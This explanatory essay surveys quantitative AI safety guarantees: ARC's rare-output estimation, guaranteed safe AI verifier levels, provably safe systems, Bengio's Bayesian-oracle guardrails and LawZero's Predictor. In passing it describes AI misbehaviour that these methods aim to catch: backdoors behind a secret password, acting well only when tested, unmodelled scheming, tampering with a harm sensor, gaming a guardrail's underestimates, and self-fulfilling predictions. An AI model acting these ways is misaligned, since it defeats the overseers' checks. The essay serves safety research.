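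The potential gain is large when the harm is rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by random testing would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. But if the conditions have the same cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Relying on the estimate therefore requires understanding the system well enough to know whether the conditions are independent.

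### Outputs that occur once in a billion runs

ARC tested some of these ideas on real but very small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next, given random input of a certain kind. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code.

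To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. If a token's probability is 1 in 10 million, that many random runs have less than a 1% chance of producing it once. The "true" figures are rough at the bottom of the range, because a one-in-a-billion token would turn up only about four times in the full set of runs.

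Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling changes the inputs to make the output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input appears 1,000 times more often than it originally would, each occurrence counts a thousandth as much. The other approach can produce an estimate without finding any input that causes the output. In its main version, the researchers record the model's internal state just before it chooses a token and split each state into two parts. They assume the parts are independent and combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that lead to the rare token.

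Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method of recombining states. A simpler method that fits a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. All the methods had some advantage over plain random sampling.

But the comparison depends heavily on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate that is ten times too low by 6.7 points and one that is ten times too high by only 1.4, which is reasonable for safety work. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone assessing a real system would not have those probabilities, because they are what the method is meant to estimate.

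Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise this adjustment and replace the score with one that stays finite at zero. They also introduce a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 internal states passes a first threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion. At each stage the method discards the states that miss the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly.

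When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the new method beats the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count for much more, recombining states can do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on its use, and that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic risks.

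A tendency to overestimate gives some protection, but none of these methods guarantees an upper bound on the true probability of a particular output. The outputs in the experiments were also single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the harms people worry about involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world.

They continue with the less accurate approach because importance sampling has to find examples of a behaviour, as a red team does, and an AI might contain behaviour that is practically impossible to trigger in testing. They compare this to SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone can estimate the probability that a random input will do so, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the output as random. An estimator based on an equally good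 understanding of an AI could detect a danger that nobody had seen an example of. But SHA-256 is an easy case, because its designers intended its output to look random. If an AI behaves badly only after a secret password, an estimator built without knowledge of the password could wrongly rate the AI as harmless.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

After these experiments, ARC turned from language models to simpler networks, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Its goal in 2025 was to find methods that match random sampling without relying on it. According to the "matching sampling principle", every type of network has an estimator that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. ARC has not proved this principle, which also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally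 defined.

Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, but a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known cases and use an average of 0 for all the others until it had an explanation for the pattern. This difference could matter for an AI that behaves well only when it detects a test.

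The Alignment Research Center reported a working method for one geometric problem. It also reported an apparent solution for networks with random weights, supported by a practical demonstration and a sketch of a proof. It had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Real AI models have many layers, and developers train all of them.

An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is one in a billion, 10,000 sampled runs will almost always give an estimate of zero. With the same computing time, an estimator that always answered zero would meet the principle's accuracy requirement. ARC expects its methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives those networks structure that an explanation can describe. This is plausible, but the results on random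 networks don't test it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which was online by June 2026, sets out the full plan from one researcher's point of view. Developers would monitor an AI's training and record each piece of structure as it formed. An estimator would use this record to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the developers would then train the AI to reduce that probability. They would need the record because the finished network might be impossible to understand by examining it. Most cryptographers believe that code can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from it beyond what it does, and a trained network could be like that.

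By then, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain networks more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. It had made much less progress on finding structure and describing it to the estimator. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind. ARC had also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining which outcomes count as good. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend most of the next six months on it.

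The plan also works only if the explanation includes whatever is dangerous. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the plan, one participant pointed out that scheming may contribute nothing to an AI's performance in training. An explanation of the AI's good performance that is limited in length might therefore omit the scheming, which would make the risk estimate too low. Someone who had since rejoined ARC replied that the answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but was not sure that the critic would find them comforting.

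## What does guaranteed safe AI promise instead of proof?

Guaranteed safe AI promises a quantitative statement about an AI system that a verifier derives from an explicit model of the world, such as "the probability of this harm is at most 1 in 10,000". The strongest guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues describe are upper limits that cannot be too low if the model is right, whereas ARC's estimators return a best guess that may be too low. Absolute proof is still included, as the case where the upper limit is zero.

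### The definition in words and symbols

Under Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. These must meet three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds only in the limit, or something comparable.
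3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. If feasible, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification is to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or a poison. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and the AI has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit. Without a world model, the specification could refer only to the orders and the AI's answers, for example by listing forbidden sequences, and a dangerous sequence missing from the list would get through.

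An appendix restates the definition in symbols:

- The policy, π, is the AI's way of acting. For each history of observations and actions, it gives the probability of every possible next action.
- The world model, *m*, takes a state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes. The set may have one member or, if the evidence does not justify a single distribution, several.
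- The specification, ψ, gives the pair (π, *m*) a score between 0 and 1.
- The verifier, V, computes or estimates that score. Its answer is a set of numbers, such as an interval.
- The permissible set contains the acceptable scores.

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies entirely within the permissible set. For the robot arm, the score could be the probability that the tip leaves the rectangle during a run, and the permissible set could run from 0 to 1 in 10,000. If the verifier returns the interval from 0 to 1 in 20,000, the arm qualifies. If it returns the interval from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, the arm does not qualify, even though its true score may be low enough. If the permissible set contained only zero, the requirement would be very close to the "never" claim.

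The score has an upper and a lower limit because Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely. An AI that only has to keep the probability of harm within the permissible set has nothing more to gain once it does so, unlike an AI told to maximise profit, which can always look for more.

The verifier may also run indefinitely and keep improving its estimate, which is a range of possible scores. As printed, the appendix requires each later range to contain the earlier ones, so the range could only widen. The intended condition is presumably the reverse. If the range can only shrink, then once it falls inside the permissible set it stays there, and engineers can stop the verifier.

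The formal definition omits two of the three conditions. Any function of the right type counts as a world model, including one in which gears never wear and nobody bumps the bench. Any set of scores can also serve as the permissible set, even the set of all scores. The requirement that the model cover all relevant effects is stated only in words, so a system can satisfy the formal definition and still be dangerous.

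### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by the strength of the guarantee each would give.

| Level | What the verifier does | What engineers know when they stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | Nothing they can put a number on |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2, randomly varied at level 3 | Which failures the tests found |
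| 4–5 | Alters inputs automatically to provoke failures, at level 5 by also looking at the AI's internal states | Which failures a more determined search found |
| 6–7 | Runs a search that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where trouble seems most likely | The same, but not how much remains |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much the search has covered | How much remains |
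| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | That the true probability in the model is no higher |
| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and they can check it themselves |

Ordinary testing ends at level 5. At levels 6 and 7 the search would eventually reach every input, but this can take a very long time. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and trying them all at a trillion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. The theorems about logical induction have the same weakness.

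At level 8, engineers can stop the search after a finite time and know how much of the input space it has covered. Suppose a controller has a million possible inputs and has behaved safely on the 990,000 checked so far. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of a failure on the next one is at most 1%, but if an attacker chooses the input, the chance could be 100%, because the attacker may know a bad one among the remaining 10,000. A level 9 verifier bounds the probability of failure itself, so the world model has to include the attacker.

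Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, because testing can miss behaviour that only a secret input triggers, or an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. An attacker might also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and the inputs change over time, partly because powerful AI changes the world it operates in.

Testing can still produce an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and the test driver never has to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a car that failed once in a million miles on average would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The estimate also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers might get used to self-driving cars and start to drive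 more aggressively around them.

The definition is less strict than this argument because its second condition allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. A system with a verifier at level 6 or 7 might therefore count as guaranteed safe. The paper's chart of verifiers includes a category for approaches that may or may not qualify.

Absolute proof is the case of level 9 in which the verifier establishes that the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. The proof about the surgical robot is an example, and it falls short of level 10 because nobody will read its 156,024 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that was very hard to find. People then need to understand only the checker, but it must be free of bugs that an AI could exploit. Lean's kernel had such a bug until July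 2026.

The levels rank guarantees by kind, not by the figures they give, so a sound bound of 60% is at level 9 even though no one would switch on a dangerous machine based on it.

### Levels for the world model

World models have their own quality scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, machine learning generates models of cause and effect, and people can test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the models.

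A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning roughly that it allows for everything physics allows. Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world. A theorem that two routines always compute the same number meets this standard, though whether a particular chip computes that number depends on the actual world.

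Engineers can use models of different levels within one system, such as a much stronger model for its sensors than for the people around it. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on the other. A level 9 verifier working with a level 1 simulator gives a sound bound only on what happens in the simulator. A third scale covers specifications, from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. A complete specification for a Friendly AI would presumably be at level 7.

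### A small chance of error at every step

The formula that gave 37% for the surgical robot after five hours comes from a footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues' reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy is safe for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right there, it is also right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². For all *n* steps, the probability is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The policy is safe as long as the model is right, so it is safe in reality for *n* steps with at least that probability.

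For example, an AI might adjust a power grid once a minute, using a model that has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong at each adjustment.

| Horizon | Steps | Assured probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,440 | 98.6% |
| One year | 525,600 | 0.5% |

To assure 99% over a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 52 million.

This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, but the chance of error at each step must be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only that each step has at most an ε chance of error overall, errors at different steps could all fall in different runs, and the guaranteed probability that the model is right at every step would drop to 1 − *n*ε. With 1,000 steps and ε at 1 in 1,000, that is zero instead of 37%.

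Proof was supposed to prevent this kind of decay, but the argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concerned changes an AI makes to itself inside a computer chip. The footnote concerns an AI that acts outside the chip, where its model can fail at any step. These possible failures bring back the per-step risk that proof was meant to remove, so the assurance shrinks as it does for an AI that rewrites itself without proof.

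The footnote covers only policies that a verifier has proved safe outright. Bian and Abate (2017) proved a related theorem for probabilistic guarantees in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. It compares two models that move between states with fixed probabilities at each step. If whatever one model can do in a step, the other can match with a probability at most ε lower, then the probability of any event that depends on the first *k* steps differs between the two by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Abate later co-authored the 2024 paper.

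If one of the two models describes the real power grid, a bound calculated in the other also holds for the grid once a correction is added. With the same ε, a calculated risk of at most 0.1% over a day becomes a real risk of at most about 1.5%, nearly all of it from the correction. Some pairs of models differ by exactly the amount of the correction, so no smaller one works for every pair. The result also depends on how "close" is defined. Under a looser definition that other researchers have used, the error can reach 100% within two steps, however small ε is.

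Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes verification easier because the proof has to cover fewer steps. It does not by itself improve the yearly figure, since a daily figure of 98.6% still compounds to about 0.5% over 365 days.

The gain has to come from detecting when the model is wrong. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller in traffic would be dangerous. If the power grid's monitor and backup prevented harm in 99 of every 100 cases in which the model failed, the effective ε would fall to 1 in 10 million and the assured probability over a year would rise to about 95%. Somebody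 would have to justify the figure of 99 in 100 as well as ε.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), published eight months before the 2024 paper, promised more. It proposes that powerful AI consist of programs that come with proofs that they meet a formal specification. Computer chips would run only these programs, and drones and DNA synthesisers would likewise act only with a proof. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

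Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the programs would generally be ordinary code. Neural networks would discover useful methods during training, and other AI tools would translate these methods into code. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, accept any AI, regardless of how it was developed or whether anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification.

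Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible", and that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling one. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a statement can be proved if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

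This is correct for a completely described computer. In principle, an engineer could list every state it can reach and either find a violation or prove that there is none. It does not follow for a machine in the physical world, where the lack of a proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. Suppose a steel stop on the workbench keeps the arm's tip inside the rectangle, and the axioms do not mention it. The tip always stays inside, but there may be no proof that it does.

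The argument also covers proofs that exist but haven't been found. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, and the shortest proof about it could be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw.

*Provably Safe Systems* discusses probability mainly in the research problems at the end. One is to develop proofs that bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". Another is to bound the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as if it were a computation. Both problems became central to the 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote. That paper lists their earlier proposal as a central example of guaranteed safe AI.

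The meaning of "guarantee" did not change uniformly. In 2013, MIRI's staff already avoided "provably friendly" because readers took it to mean certainty. Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the only "absolutely trustable information" comes from mathematical proof. On the 2024 paper's scales, their proposal combines a level 9 verifier that returns zero with a level 4 world model based on physics.

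Requiring such an accurate model makes the language of proof easier to defend, since (1 − ε)ⁿ stays close to 1 if ε is small enough. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best theories of physics may be completely accurate in some domains, including those that matter for today's AI systems. But they expect models at this level to be immensely difficult to produce and verify computationally, and the attack that flips bits in memory chips shows how easily a model can leave out physics that matters.

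ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, supports both kinds of guarantee. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect. It now thinks international agreement is unlikely to come in time. It also moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. ARIA (2025) had said that a dedicated machine-learning team seemed less valuable because general AI progress would probably supply many of the same capabilities.

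The programme's May 2026 plan includes formally verified software like seL4, which is guaranteed by a proof. It also includes limits on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. A power grid operator cannot promise there will be no blackouts, but might be able to show that an AI controller adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. As AI agents write more of the proofs, ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and it is funding tools to help people audit them.

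## How can harm be bounded when the true model of the world is unknown?

If several models of the world fit the data, one can keep them all and judge each action by a pessimistic model that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* develops this idea. Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors weight each model, which they call a theory, by how well it explains the data. They then derive upper limits on the probability of harm under the true theory without having to identify it. Before an AI acts, a guardrail could block the action if this limit exceeds a threshold.

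### A committee with one correct expert

Bengio and colleagues start by imagining a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and exactly one is correct, but nobody knows which. Each member states the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

Suppose nine members estimate the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth estimates it at 50%. The average is about 5%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate, 50%, cannot be too low, because the correct member's estimate is at most 50%.

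The highest estimate of harm from any theory may be far too high, and a single implausible theory that predicts disaster from every action could block them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore account for each theory's plausibility, measured by its posterior probability. Their results differ in how they use the posterior to decide which pessimistic theories to consider.

### Independent data

In the simplest case, every observation comes independently from the same source, like repeated runs of the robot arm under unchanged conditions. If the true theory has a nonzero prior probability and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior probability approaches 100% as data accumulate.

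The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as the limit. After the arm's 100 clean runs, for example, the posterior was 0.961 for sound gears and 0.039 for worn ones. The products are about 0.0001 for sound gears (0.961 × 1/10,000) and 0.0004 for worn ones (0.039 × 1/100), so the limit is 1 in 100, the probability of harm with worn gears. The weighted average was about 1 in 2,000, which would be too low if the gears were worn.

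Once there are enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. If it picks a rival, that rival must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. Otherwise, it picks the true theory. In both cases, the limit is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. After 250 clean runs, sound gears have the larger product and the limit drops to 1 in 10,000. But worn gears have an 8% chance of producing 250 clean runs in a row, in which case the limit would be a hundred times too low.

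### When the AI's actions affect the data

An AI's actions influence what it observes next, so its data are not independent, and the posterior of the true theory may never approach 100%. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and gives the first observation a 1% chance, while a rival theory gives it 100%. After that, both theories make the same predictions. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory drops to about 0.00001 and stays there, because no later observation favours either theory.

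Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers permit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, this floor is 0.00001.

A share price can illustrate the result. Imagine a share whose price is always 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If that probability starts at 0.001, the price starts at 1,000. If the true theory generates the data, the price does not rise on average. For the posterior to fall to 0.00001, the price would have to reach 100,000. If the chance of this were above 1%, an investor could buy at 1,000, plan to sell at 100,000, and expect a profit. Because the price does not rise on average, no such expected profit is possible, so the chance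 is at most 1%.

Bengio and colleagues derive a weak limit from this floor: the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same figures, the divisor is 0.00001, which multiplies the largest product by 100,000. A largest product of 0.0005 would give a limit of 5,000%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. To certify an action at 1 in 10,000, the largest product would have to be at most one in a billion.

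The stronger limit avoids this multiplication. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps a running total of the posteriors. It retains a theory if its posterior is at least α times the running total, which includes that theory's posterior. The limit is the highest probability of harm among the retained theories. The table shows how this works with four made-up theories.

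| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior as a share of the total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.900 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.990 | 9.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.9% | 1 in 50 |
| D | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 |

If α is 5%, the guardrail retains A and B, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If α is 0.5%, it also retains C, and the limit rises to 1 in 50. If α is below 0.1%, it retains all four, and the limit is 50%.

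The theorem requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true theory, which is 0.00001 in the example. Then, with probability at least 99%, the true theory is always among those retained. The chance of failure, at most 1%, covers all the guardrail's decisions together, so it does not grow with time, unlike the risk of a model error at each step.

To choose α, however, the designers need to know how small the prior of the true theory might be. If that prior is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, setting α just below 0.00001 provides no guarantee.

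### An AI that tampers with the record

The stronger limit may also help with an AI that interferes with the record of its own harm. Suppose a contact sensor records whether the robot arm has hit someone. Under one theory, "harm" means the arm hit a person, and under another it means the sensor recorded a hit. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data alone can never show which is right.

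If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably retains both theories. If disabling the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it. It may be unable to block later attempts, because once the sensor has failed, the false record counts as evidence against the correct theory.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An action's average reward is the number of places in which both lists have a 1, and random noise moves each actual reward up or down. The agent starts with an equal prior on all 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the true list has a prior of about 0.001. The agent favours actions that it expects to give high rewards.

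If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, Bengio and colleagues set this level at roughly the average reward of the best action in a typical game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten actions.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 games. Each rejects an action if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold.

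| Guardrail | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true probability | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 10% |
| Average | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Independent data | The probability under the theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Stronger limit | The highest probability among the retained theories | Depends on α |

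The fourth guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. Raising α generally increased the reward, but at a threshold of 10% the reward eventually fell because so many games ended early. For intermediate values of α, the results were similar to those of the simple average.

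Even the guardrail that knew the true probabilities permitted many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because small risks accumulate over many steps. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. To keep the risk for a whole game to 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% per step.

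The theorem is also of little use at the values of α that let the agent earn much. In this game, it guarantees that the limit is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. That is about 99% if α is 0.00001, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. The middling values of α were presumably well above 0.001.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the limit was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was large, the limit was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. The overall result was good because of the less dangerous actions, where a mistake matters less.

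### The true theory must have some prior probability

All these results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. Bengio describes this assumption as "a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper.

If the true theory has no prior probability, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior is split equally between two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Whenever there have been 12 more heads than tails, the odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of the first theory. A fair coin will eventually reach that lead, lose it, and build up an equal lead in tails. The posterior will keep swinging forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

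*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique of the paper, argues that this assumption restates the original problem, because checking it would require verifying that one of the AI's theories correctly describes the world in every detail relevant to harm. The critique adds that if the assumption is false, the guarantee is lost entirely rather than weakened.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions across all the data come closest to those of the true theory. But such a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, so the critique is right about the harm limit. It goes too far in treating the assumption as equivalent to the guarantee, since it is easier to list possibilities that include the truth than to know which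 one is true. Listing all 1,024 possibilities in the bandit game is trivial, but nobody knows how to make a list that includes the truth for an AI that acts in the open world.

Broadening the prior can also leave the true theory with a very small prior probability. One common way to include every theory that a computer could represent is to halve the prior for each extra bit in the theory's description. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If that theory were true, a failure chance of 1% would require α to be below about 10⁻³⁰³, so the guardrail would have to retain extremely implausible theories. Data can eliminate theories that make wrong predictions, but not one that agrees with everything observed so far and predicts that the next action will cause a catastrophe.

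### What would it take to build the guardrail?

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help to limit it.

Other problems are computational. The theorems assume an exact posterior, but outside small games there are too many theories to calculate one. The guardrail must also find the most pessimistic plausible theory before every action, and a complete theory of the data may be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to make these estimates and to use partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong.

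One goal is to let people specify harm in ordinary language, which requires a way to turn an ambiguous sentence into something that has a probability. The method must also allow for errors in the neural network's estimates, because an agent might learn to propose exactly those actions whose risk the network underestimates. None of the theorems limits this danger, because they concern the exact posterior.

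When Bengio and colleagues announced the paper in August 2024, co-author Matt MacDermott agreed that the hard part was obtaining a "Bayesian oracle", a machine that can supply the posterior. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio was hopeful because estimates of the posterior can become more accurate as computing power grows. More computing power could therefore make the guardrail safer, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe, more powerful AI means more danger.

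### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2026, Bengio and a larger team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a proposal from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that he helps to lead. The paper proposes training something close to such an oracle, a "Predictor" that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

The training data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement is recorded as a fact, but a sentence on a website is recorded only as something somebody wrote. The Predictor then has to explain why they wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the sentence is true. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for preparing such data but do not provide a finished procedure.

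Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. An AI could learn to do the same if its training rewarded predictions that came true after their release. The Predictor would therefore learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still predict the consequences of releasing an answer, which the guardrail relies on it to do.

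Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

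This guardrail averages the probability of harm over the possible theories, weighting each by its posterior probability, rather than using the most pessimistic theory's estimate. The designers therefore have to allow for error when they set the threshold.

### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Training produces a long series of imperfect predictors before it gets close to the posterior. One of them might underestimate harm in a way that lets a disaster past the guardrail. The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this.

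Bounding harm first requires a definition of "dangerous". Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a set amount over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2.7 in a million, and a risk of 10% into about 23%.

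Next, they sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random.
- *C*_bad is a factor that limits how much training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

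At every step of training, the probability that the current predictor is dangerous is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Suppose that before training, at most 3 in a million predictors in each band are dangerous, and that training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band by at most 50. The chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is then at most 150 in a million, or 0.015%. This holds however much training moves predictors between bands, because the limit is the same in every band.

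Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither is directly computable in practice. They propose testing their estimates by training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but the experiment could not confirm the claim, because the search might miss dangerous predictors.

### Are the two quantities small?

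Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is small because a serious disaster would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, making 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of predictors in a band make any particular mistake and the mistakes are independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors makes all of them.

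They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends on independence almost entirely. A neural network uses the same internal machinery for every question, so one fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 predictor in 1,000 consistently overlooked harm that builds up gradually, *R*_shell could be about 1 in 1,000. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors tend to occur together.

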